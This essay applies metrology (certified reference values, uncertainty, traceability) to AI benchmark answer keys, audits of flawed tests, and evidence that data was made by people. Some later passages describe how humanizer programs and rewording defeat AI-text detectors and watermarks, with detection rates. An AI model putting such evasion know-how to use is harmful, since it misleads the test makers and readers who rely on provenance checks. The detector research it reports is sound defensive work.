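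The usual requirements to state an uncertainty and establish traceability do not work for categories. The standard guide to measurement uncertainty has no method for them, and the official definition of traceability requires a chain of calibrations, which does not exist for an identification such as that of a maple leaf. ISO 33406 therefore recommends that the producer state its confidence instead of an uncertainty, either as a probability or in words such as "very confident", provided that it explains the scale. It also recommends replacing the chain of calibrations with the name of any reference on which the identification critically depends, such as the preserved specimen with which a botanist compared the leaf.

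A producer can also rely on where the material came from. ISO's final draft of the standard asks for unbroken evidence from the origin to the final packaging, with some further confirmation of identity. Expert judgement is acceptable too, and the draft gives asbestos fibres and tissue samples as cases that depend on it. The draft describes deciding when the evidence is sufficient as "somewhat subjective" and suggests peer review.

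This is much closer to a labelled dataset than the liver is. A pathologist who labels a tissue image for an AI test already does the kind of work ISO 33406 describes. But applying the standard to test data is an extrapolation, since its detailed annexes deal with DNA and proteins. It also sets no binding requirements of its own, only recommendations.

Certifying a batch also differs from certifying each unit. Every vial in a batch of maple powder should contain the same species, so a producer can check some vials and infer the rest. In a dataset, each item has its own reference answer. ISO 33406 allows for individually certified units and doesn't require a uniformity test for them, but the producer then has to establish the value of every one. Checking a sample of items gives a rough estimate of how many reference answers are wrong, but doesn't show whether a particular unchecked item is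 one of them. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers in a large dataset are wrong, experts would have to check about 300 and find no errors.

A more mathematical treatment comes mainly from NPL, the British metrology institute. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose that a model which sorts things into categories should give a probability for each category and not only its best guess. The list of probabilities then plays the part that a probability curve plays for a quantity. They compare several ways of reducing the list to one number. A common one is entropy, which for *K* categories with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>K</sub> is

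*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log<sub>K</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>

It is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. With four options, 97% on B and 1% on each of the others gives 0.12, while an even split between B and C gives 0.5.

Bilson and colleagues tried this on satellite maps of land cover and on the detection of irregular heartbeats by wearable devices. Their framework covers model outputs, but a test producer could apply it to the answer key and record "B, 97%" where most keys have only "B". The producer could then calculate how many answers in the key are expected to be wrong, which would be about 30 for 1,000 items at 97% each. That works only if the experts who give 97% are right 97% of the time, and somebody has to check this by re-examining a sample.

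Metrologists haven't agreed on whether identifying a category counts as measurement. The third edition of their vocabulary reserves "measurement" for quantities and calls the identification of a category "examination", while some NIST publications use "measurement" for both. There is also no agreed way to express the uncertainty of a category. AI evaluators may therefore have to wait a long time for metrology to supply a finished method.

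### Which part is the instrument?

In the comparison so far, the AI system corresponds to the laboratory that receives the liver. This fits a system that reads chest X-rays, because the X-rays have established diagnoses that the system tries to reproduce, and its errors show how well it works as an instrument. The test items are the reference, so the evaluation depends on a correct answer key.

The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot. A laboratory that gets the correct cadmium value has shown that it can measure cadmium in liver, but nobody concludes that it can also test drinking water for bacteria. People draw similarly broad conclusions from chatbot scores.

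Evaluators of chatbots often describe their work the other way round, as measuring the model. The model is then like flour on a cook's scale, and the scale is the whole test set-up, made up of the items, prompt wording, settings and grading software. To check this scale, as a cook would with a certified weight, evaluators would need a frozen model, whose files never change and whose score several careful laboratories have already established.

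Suppose those laboratories agree that the frozen model scores 71.4% on a certain test, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. A new laboratory runs the same model and gets 69.0%, with a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points. By the rule for the liver, the two scores should differ by no more than 2 × √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.6 points. They differ by 2.4, so the laboratory should look for a fault before it tests anything else. Perhaps its software cuts off long answers, or the laboratory is using a newer version of the AI judge.

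Frozen models are attractive because laboratories using them this way only have to agree on the model's score, and nobody needs to know the correct answers. For the same reason, comparing their scores cannot reveal errors in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, every laboratory will mark the same items incorrectly and still agree on the score.

The developer must also release the model's files, since a company can alter or withdraw a model it offers only over the internet. Testing with an old model may not reveal faults in a laboratory's set-up that affect newer models. For example, if the set-up handles web searches badly, a frozen model that never searches the web will still get its usual score.

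Evaluators need both frozen models and certified test items as references. Frozen models are the easier place to start, because any laboratory with enough computing power can run one and publish the result. They would make scores more comparable, but checking whether the rewarded answers are correct requires certified items.

### A certificate for a 1,000-item test

Here is what such a certificate could look like for an invented test of medicine doses. Its structure comes from the liver certificate, and its treatment of categories comes from ISO 33406.

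| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Dose-1000, version 1.0, with the checksum of the file |
| What the score measures | The percentage of these 1,000 dose calculations for which a system picks the correct option, in one attempt, without web access or a calculator |
| Origin | 40 hospital pharmacists wrote the items between June and September 2026 and signed a statement that they had not used AI; the producer keeps their drafts |
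| Certified property | The correct option, A to D, for each item |
| Confidence in the key | Experts rechecked 200 randomly chosen items and found 6 wrong keys: an error rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6% |
| Method of checking | Two pharmacists answered each of the 200 items without seeing the key, and a third settled disagreements |
| Reference | The national dosing guide, September 2026 edition |
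| Minimum sample | All 1,000 items |
| Intended use | Estimating how accurately a system calculates doses of the kinds in the test |
| Not suitable for | Ranking systems less than 6 points apart; deciding whether a system is safe to use with patients |
| Valid until | 31 December 2027, or earlier if items leak or the guide changes a dose in the test |

The interval is wide because 200 items is a small sample. It means the whole test could contain about 10 to 60 wrong keys. The pharmacists answer without seeing the key because people who see a suggested answer tend to accept it. They could still make the same mistake as the question's author, for instance if they all learned an outdated rule, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher than the check's estimate.

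The warning about ranking follows from the 3% error rate in the key. In the worst case, one system repeats every mistake in the key and gains 3 points, while another answers those items correctly and loses 3. The gap between their scores is then off by 6 points, or by 12 at the upper end of the interval. Unrelated systems would rarely come close to either figure, but the producer cannot know which systems a buyer will compare.

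Correcting the six keys helps only a little because, at the same error rate, about 24 of the 800 unchecked items also have wrong keys, or 2.4% of the test. The producer could have those items rechecked too. If each pharmacist needs 15 minutes per item, the first 200 items took 100 hours of work and the other 800 would take 400 more. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a test that developers use to choose between leading models.

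### Tests that never define what they measure

The second line of that certificate would be blank for many existing tests, which is the most serious objection to certifying them. A precise uncertainty is of little use if nobody knows what the number refers to. The problem is particularly bad in tests of AI safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% based their definitions, or the indirect measures they used, on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They classified the tests by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

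In 79% of the tests, the main or only result was a pass rate or failure rate. A rude reply and instructions for a weapon count equally in such a rate, unless the test also grades severity. Only 36 of the 210 tests graded severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their grades. Few test makers have checked how their scale relates to what happens to users, so readers can't assume that halving a model's toxicity score halves the harm to its users.

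Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. The most relevant is that test makers should name the harm they are testing for, say how they recognise it and whose values they apply, and explain how the score relates to real-world harm. Another is that they should record the exact versions of everything involved, including the model's files, the prompts and any AI judge. A laboratory would need the same records to use a frozen model as a reference.

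They also propose weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the paper's example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these two kinds made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. By the formula, the model would wrongly answer a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 requests overall, and a sexual one about once in every 110. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Users' exposure therefore differs by a factor of about 800, although the failure rates differ by a factor of seven. The formula doesn't measure harm, since one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many sexual ones, but its result has a definite meaning that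 a refusal rate alone lacks.

A good reference needs more than a good definition. To illustrate their advice, Yu and colleagues built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They based it on national survey data and clinical rating scales, so what it measures is unusually clear. An AI model graded all the responses. An expert also graded 30 of them, and the two gave the same grade 77% of the time. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

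Metrology partly answers the objection, because some accepted measurands are defined by the procedure used to measure them. The certified values for arsenic, cadmium and lead in the liver apply only to a named family of techniques, because all the accepted results came from those techniques. ISO also lists octane numbers and hardness scales among the conventional scales that reference materials support. A test producer can likewise certify "the percentage of these 500 requests that the system refuses under these conditions", which is a legitimate measurand even if nobody can define safety.

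The octane number is useful, though, because fuel with too low a number makes engines knock, as drivers and engineers can confirm. Most safety scores have no comparable link to events outside the test. Until researchers show that systems with better scores do less harm in use, a certificate for such a test should describe the procedure and leave out the word "safety".

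## Where correct answers can come from

Like the chain behind the cook's weight, which ends in a constant of nature, the chain behind an answer key has to end somewhere. Nobody should trust the key more than the source at the end of its chain. Test makers have six main sources of correct answers, listed here from most to least trustworthy.

| Source | What it certifies | Main cost | How it fails |
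|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory measurement | The value of a quantity in a real sample, with an uncertainty | Samples, instruments, staff | Wrong sample, or a result too close to a cut-off |
| Machine-checked proof | That a formal statement follows from stated axioms | Translating the question into formal language | The statement does not match the question |
| Later event | What happened | Waiting | Vague questions, luck |
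| Program tests | That code passes these particular tests | Writing good tests | The tests reject good code or accept bad code |
| Independent experts | What qualified people conclude | Specialists' time | Gaps in knowledge, shared habits |
| Agreement among AI models | That the models give the same answer | Very little | Shared mistakes |

A source's rank matters only for questions it can settle. No laboratory can measure whether a translation reads well, so translators are the best reference for that. Measurement ranks first because it is the only source with an established way to state the uncertainty of every link in the chain behind an answer. Proof would rank first if people could put questions into formal language without mistakes.

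### Measurements and later events

A laboratory result can trace back to the International System of Units, as the cadmium value of the liver powder does. It can also settle a category that depends on a cut-off. Bilson and colleagues give the example of whether mercury in water meets a limit. Suppose the limit is 1.0 µg/L and a laboratory finds 0.92, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06. The result is 1.33 standard uncertainties below the limit, so if the errors follow a bell curve, the water meets the limit with a probability of about 91%, and the answer key can record that probability. But every new item needs a new sample, and few questions people ask chatbots are about something a laboratory can measure.

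Forecasting contests use future events as their reference. The organisers might ask whether a central bank will raise interest rates by March, and name the bank's announcement as the source that will settle it. The answer doesn't exist when the systems make their forecasts, so it cannot have leaked, and no AI model can have written it. Ambiguous wording can still make the reference a matter of opinion. If the question is whether a company will "launch" a product and the company starts a small trial, the organisers have to decide whether that counts.

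A single event is also weak evidence of whether a forecast of 70% was a good one. Contests often use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If every event in a series has a 50% chance, a forecaster who always gives 60% scores only 0.01 worse on average than one who always gives 50%, but the difference on any one question varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes about 400 unrelated questions before the average difference is twice its standard error. It takes more if many of the questions depend on the same election or war. Once the events have happened, the questions can't reliably test newer models, whose training data may include news of the outcomes.

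### Proofs and program tests

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, and a proof that passes almost certainly establishes the statement as written. But somebody first has to translate the question into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a simple example of a translation error that Lean will accept, in which the translator writes "prime" where the original has "odd".

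Such mistakes are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 problems from five Lean tests and their variants. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings. Most were only possible faults, and some concerned copies of the same problem, but about 400 came with computer-checked evidence, such as a counterexample to the theorem that systems were supposed to prove. Some faults arise because Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0 in the natural numbers, so a statement can look right but mean something else. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in one popular test.

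Careful experts do better but still make mistakes. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed each translation in depth. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. They also found that 7 of the published papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The mathematicians confirmed and fixed these faults before release. Having AI check its own translations is less reliable. In *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of such checks before a person constructed counterexamples.

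The checking software can fail as well. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let at least three invalid proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to succeed. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter checker.

Program tests are also automatic, but they prove much less. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and then hidden tests run. Passing shows only that the code does what those tests check, and programmers originally wrote them to check one particular fix.

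Three engineers vetted every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function any other name. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't include. In one case, the description covered one problem with a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

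OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and urged others to do the same, but withdrew that advice after auditing the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI has an interest in such findings, since its models lose points because of faulty tests. But some of the faults help models. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

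### Experts, and models that agree

A panel of experts can answer questions that no proof or instrument can settle, provided its members know the narrow field. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers. On average they matched the answer key 73.3% of the time, and the best reached 80% overall, but one scored 94.1% on questions from his own speciality. A test maker who hires chemists without regard to speciality may therefore get a much worse key than one who matches each question to a specialist.

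Experts who work separately can still make the same mistakes, and AI models often do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI models and scientists judged the significance of points raised in reviews of research papers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of AI models agreed at 0.83 to 0.88 and pairs of scientists at 0.44. The models seem to share a standard, but no direct evidence shows whether it is better or worse than the scientists'.

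Models can also agree with one another and still miss outright errors. The arguments in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), a mathematics paper written with AI help, had received several independent AI reviews. Those reviews missed gaps that GPT-5.6-Sol's translation of the paper into Lean exposed. The same model then repaired the gaps, so the process had lacked a strict check rather than the ability to do the mathematics.

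### The chain behind one image label

Many answers depend on more than one of these sources. For example, an AI system might have to classify a small lump on a CT scan of a patient's lung as malignant or benign. A pathologist examines tissue from the lump under a microscope and reports cancer. Three radiologists then compare the scan with the biopsy record and mark the lump that was sampled. A clerk enters "malignant" in the dataset, and an evaluator compares this label with the system's answer. The figures below are invented.

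| Link | What can go wrong | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology result | The laboratory swaps two samples, or the pathologist misreads the tissue | 98% chance of being right |
| Panel reading | The radiologists mark a neighbouring lump | 96% |
| Dataset label | The clerk copies the wrong entry | 99% |
| Score | The sample of images is small: 440 matches in 500 | 88%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points |

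If the three possible failures are unrelated, the chance that all the links hold is 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.93. The label should then read "malignant, 93%". This follows the proposal by Bilson and colleagues to pass a category's probabilities along with it from one step to the next.

If every label in the dataset is equally uncertain, about 7% of the 500 labels are wrong. With two categories, a system whose own mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels matches the key in two ways: both are right, or both are wrong. If *a* is its true accuracy, then

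0.88 = 0.93*a* + 0.07(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≈ 0.94. But a system that learned from the same hospital's labels might repeat all the wrong ones, and then its true accuracy would be only 0.88 − 0.07 = 0.81. The gap between 81% and 94% is much larger than the margin from having only 500 images, so money would be better spent on checking labels than on collecting scans.

"Benign" labels usually have a different chain of evidence, because doctors seldom take tissue from a lump that looks harmless. The evidence is often a later scan showing that the lump has not grown. A certificate for the dataset should state the two kinds of evidence separately. Neither chain is traceable to the International System of Units, because one ends in a pathologist's judgement of some cells and the other in what happened to the patient.

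### What audits of answer keys have found

Auditors have rechecked many popular tests in recent years. Researchers re-examined 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and published them as MMLU-Redux (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024). The research organisation FutureHouse used people and AI to compare chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine six physics tests and find the cause of each apparent mistake by a model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, on most of which the leading models had disagreed or been marked wrong.

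| Test | Auditors | Faults | Effect on the order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | *Are We Done with MMLU?* | About 6.5% of questions | Changed in subjects with many errors |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, in The Decoder | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading | No comparison; FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set |
| HLE, all subjects | Zhai and colleagues | 1,143 of 2,500 items revised, 689 uncertain | None overall; on the revised questions, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first |
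| Six physics tests | Ansari and colleagues | Of 308 apparent mistakes, 194 came from the test, 95 from the grading and 19 from the model | New leader on three tests |
| Medical questions | *From Small to Large* | 125 of 612 keys | Only two tied models separated |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks | No corrected ranking |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 27% to 34% of 731 tasks | No corrected ranking |

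The percentages are not comparable, because some auditors deliberately looked where they expected trouble. For example, the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified make up at least 16% of the whole test, but nobody has reported how many faults the other 362 tasks contain. The percentages also depend on what counts as a fault. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up checks by the test's makers, in which experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every question on which even one expert dissented gave 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

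Corrections have generally raised scores a good deal without changing the order of the models much. The exceptions tend to involve small sets of questions. In MMLU's virology section, where more than half the questions were faulty, removing them moved one Llama model from 16th place to first. But that left only about 43 questions, on which a score of 90% has a margin of about 9 points either way, so the new order is not very reliable either. (The same paper reports that GPT-4's score on another subject fell from 91% to 43% after the removal of faulty questions. That is possible only if at least 84% of the questions were faulty, so it is probably a mistake.)

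The choice of questions to audit may explain two of the three changes of leader on physics tests. GPT-5.6-Sol overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro on PHYBench and UGPhysics, but the physicists had examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got wrong in every attempt of a separate set of runs. Removing the flawed ones therefore probably took fewer points from GPT-5.6-Sol than from Gemini, while any flawed questions on which only Gemini had lost points stayed in. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead on PHYBench was also just 0.3 points over 87 questions. On the third test, CMT-Benchmark, the physicists checked every question, but GPT-5.6-Sol had trailed the previous leader, Kimi K3, by only half a point.

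Model rankings can stay stable after a label audit because the audit missed the errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined how label corrections affected 103 image models. On the ImageNet-A test, corrections proposed by AI judges left the models' order almost unchanged, but those judges had missed nearly all the errors a human annotator found.

### When the system may be right and the key wrong

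As systems improve, a disagreement with the answer key becomes more likely to result from an error in the key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a system gets 30% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated, then the key is wrong and the system right on 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% of questions. The reverse happens on 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%, so the key is wrong in about 11% of these disagreements. If a better system gets only 2% of questions wrong, the figures become 4.9% and 1.9%, and the key is wrong in 72% of disagreements.

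A very high score can be a bad sign for the same reason. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels in a widely used set of scanned documents are wrong, yet the top published score is 98.8%. If the test portion has the same error rate, a model that sorted every document correctly would score below 90%, and the top-scoring model must have learned the labellers' habits well enough to reproduce nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels.

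Evaluators can use disagreement to decide which keys to check first. Land and Bikel fit a curve to each question that gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the key with probability *c* and very strong ones with probability *d*. The method fits the curve once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second version fits better, stronger models match the key less often, so the key may be wrong.

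GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong answer keys. It did so by combining the verdicts of several strong models, so the 95% is partly another measure of agreement among AI models. The method also cannot distinguish a wrong key from a tricky question that all the strongest models get wrong. It is therefore useful for listing items for people to check, but not reliable enough to correct keys automatically.

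The check itself needs some care, because reviewers who know which answer came from the AI may trust it too much or too little. *From Small to Large* and several other recent studies each use parts of a sound procedure, which put together would look like this:

1. Mix the disputed questions with undisputed ones and hide which is which. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the organisers shuffled the 20 questions that models answered best with the 20 they answered worst. The undisputed questions also give reviewers a chance to find errors that the key and the systems share.
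2. Have each reviewer answer the question before seeing any answer. The Claude auditor in *From Small to Large* did this, though it had the key in front of it, which a stricter design would avoid.
3. Show the reviewer both answers in random order and in the same format, without saying which is the key's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who saw a model's differing judgement deferred to it more often when the topic lay outside their own speciality.
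4. Ask someone to defend the published key. In *From Small to Large*, a second AI reviewer had this task, and 125 of the 136 initial objections survived.
5. Let reviewers who still disagree discuss the evidence, and record their reasons along with their original answers. The researchers behind *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) settled 62 disputed cases in this way, after withholding the output of every automated evaluator from the annotators.

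The reviewers can then keep the key, correct it, accept both answers or withdraw the question. They should not simply adopt the answer most models chose. *From Small to Large* included 94 questions on which no model matched the key but at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer. The objection to the key survived review for 59 of them, and in 45 the reviewer's answer matched the models'. These figures may overstate how often the models were right, because the reviewers were also AI and clinicians have not yet checked the results.

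Reviewers can sometimes judge a system that knows more than any of them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A physicist, for example, may be able to follow a derivation that she could not have produced. When reviewers can't check an answer, the test maker needs a source from higher up the ranking, such as an experiment or a formal proof. If none is available, the test maker should remove the question, because nobody can tell whether an answer to it is correct.

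### When there is no fact to find

This procedure assumes that a correct answer exists. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates two kinds of question about medical notes written by AI. Whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a question of fact, so if two clinicians disagree, one is wrong. Whether the note is complete enough is partly a matter of professional opinion, so clinicians who disagree may both have good reasons. The paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered. The AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

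More training or discussion may not make experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated chatbot replies after a 90-minute session on how to use the scale. On boundaries, one expert rated 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. They had understood the instructions but held different views on what a chatbot must disclaim. One of them said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The study covers one small panel, so other panels may agree more.

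The choice of who settles disputed cases can also change the result. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in AI-written medical text, had either medical experts or fact checkers settle them, and the measured precision of the human annotators varied notably with that choice. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critiques of AI tests and concluded that no test is neutral, because technical decisions always involve decisions about values.

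For such questions, the reference is a convention, and a certificate can record what a defined group of people decided under written rules. If 50 licensed therapists, recruited by a stated method, rate a chatbot's reply and 34 call it harmful, the certified value is 68%, with a standard uncertainty of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50), or about 6.6 percentage points. Recording only "harmful" would make this reply look the same as one that all 50 called harmful.

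Others can test this value by recruiting a second panel of 50 in the same way, which should get a share within about 19 percentage points of the first. If it doesn't, the recruitment or the rules are less well defined than stated in the certificate. A successful repeat would show that the convention is stable, but not that therapists are the right people to ask. A patients' group might choose a different convention, and a legislature, a regulator or a professional body would have to decide between the two.

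Test makers can rely less on convention by splitting a question into factual parts and parts that need judgment. For example, anyone can check whether a reply to a suicidal user includes a crisis line and call the number to see if it works, but a panel has to judge whether the reply is warm enough. The certificate should list these results separately, because a single "safety" label would make the panel's opinion look like a verified fact.

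## Showing that data was not made by AI

Some references have to come from people or from the real world, even if an AI model could have produced something just as good. Examples include human translations and a photograph offered as a record of a real street. Test makers can use several kinds of evidence to show where such items came from, but each proves something narrower than "a person made this".

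| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Archive from before late 2022 | The item is older than ChatGPT | Whether somebody altered it later or used an earlier AI tool |
| Cryptographic timestamp | This exact file existed by a certain date | Who or what made it |
| Signed capture record | A certain device or program signed this file and its history | Whether the camera was pointing at a real scene |
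| Watermark | A certain company's model produced the item | Where items without a watermark came from |
| AI-text detector | The wording resembles AI output | Whether the text is disguised AI output |
| Supervised collection | An identified person produced the item while someone watched | What the person had learned from an AI model beforehand |

### Dates and signatures

An item dated before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was very probably made by a human, if the date is right. But Burden, Chiodo and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that anyone can change the date stored with a file.

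A cryptographic timestamp is much harder to fake. It relies on a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The owner computes the file's hash and publishes it somewhere that nobody can later alter, such as a printed newspaper or a public blockchain. Years later, anyone with the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. One published hash can cover a whole archive, because a program can hash the files' hashes together in pairs, then repeat the process with the results until one hash remains. Proving that a particular file was among a million takes about 20 of the intermediate hashes. In 2017 the programmer Peter Todd used this method to timestamp about 750 million files in the Internet Archive with a single Bitcoin transaction.

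A published hash shows that a file existed by the date the hash was published, not that a person made the file. The difference hardly matters for an essay hashed in 2017, because no model of the time could write a coherent essay, but a timestamp from 2026 is no evidence that a person wrote the essay. Archives can't backdate timestamps for files they already hold. An archive that hashes its files today can later prove that they haven't changed since, but users have to trust whoever kept the files before then.

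The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for giving photographs a signed history. A camera that follows the standard attaches a record containing a hash of the picture and details such as the time and the device, then signs the record with a secret key. If someone crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds and signs its own entry. An AI image generator can also attach a record that labels the picture as synthetic.

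A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key signed the file, but the file's record of origin can still mislead. A camera will sign a sharp photograph of an AI image on a screen. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera had not taken. A missing record does not show whether AI made a picture, because most cameras do not produce one and many websites remove it from uploaded pictures.

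### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its model's output. In a common scheme for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division after every word. The model then prefers green words slightly. A person who doesn't know the key uses green words about half the time, so a checker who has the key can count the green words, *G*, among the text's *T* words and calculate

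*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (½√*T*)

If a 200-word text has 130 green words, *z* is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would score that high. If someone then replaces half the words, at best about 65 of the 100 surviving words and 50 of the 100 new ones are green. That gives 115 green words and a *z* of 2.1, which about one human text in 50 would reach.

A watermark is therefore good evidence that a text came from a model, but its absence is poor evidence that a person wrote it. The writer may have reworded the output or used a model without a watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can turn the watermark off.

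### What passes a detector

Detectors need no cooperation from AI companies, so test makers often use them to clean up a pool of collected text. Suppose a pool of 1,000 texts contains 300 by AI, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the human texts. It removes 270 AI texts and 14 human ones. The remaining pool has 30 AI texts and 686 human texts, so it is still 30/716, or about 4%, AI. In general, if *p* is the AI share of the pool, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the AI share of what passes is

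*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With the same 30% pool, other detection rates give very different results.

| Case | AI texts that pass, of 300 | AI share of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 30 | 4.2% |
| A newer model cuts detection to 75% | 75 | 9.9% |
| Writers disguise a third of the AI texts, and the detector catches 4% of those | 116 | 14.5% |
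| Writers disguise all the AI texts | 288 | 29.6% |
| 97% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9 | 1.3% |

The last row uses the best recent results. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the entirely AI-made texts. Among 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but other tests have produced similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. With samples of that size, the true error rates could still be as high as 1.5%.

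In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite the abstracts of 642 academic papers, then ran the results through a "humanizer", a program sold for evading detectors. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged about 4% or fewer of these disguised texts. Newer detectors can resist such programs better. In *IdeaLens* (2026), various disguises lowered Pangram 4's detection rate by only 5 percentage points on average. But one humanizer lowered it from 98% to 79%, and lowered the rate of another detector, EditLens, from 90% to zero. A test maker cannot know which humanizer a contributor has used, or whether the detector's developers have seen it.

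New models have been a smaller problem for detectors lately. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 200 stories that appeared after the detectors' training data ended, and accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on older fiction. The 75% in the table is therefore pessimistic for undisguised text, although a future model might write quite differently.

NIST has run its own contest between AI writers and detectors. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, report that eleven teams entered detectors and six entered systems that summarised sets of about 25 news articles. The main measure was the chance that a detector rates a random AI summary as more likely to be AI than a random human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 1, depending on the pairing of detector and writing system. In the worst pairing, the detector rated nearly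 every AI summary as more human than the human ones. Another team's detector scored above 0.99 against more than 20 sets of AI summaries. Detectors improved over the three rounds, but NIST's own comparison texts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. NIST's *GenAI* programme has also planned a text contest in which detectors must estimate what share of readers would believe each text, as well as detect AI writing. NIST gives October 2026 as the launch date for this contest and one on image watermarks, and has not yet posted results.

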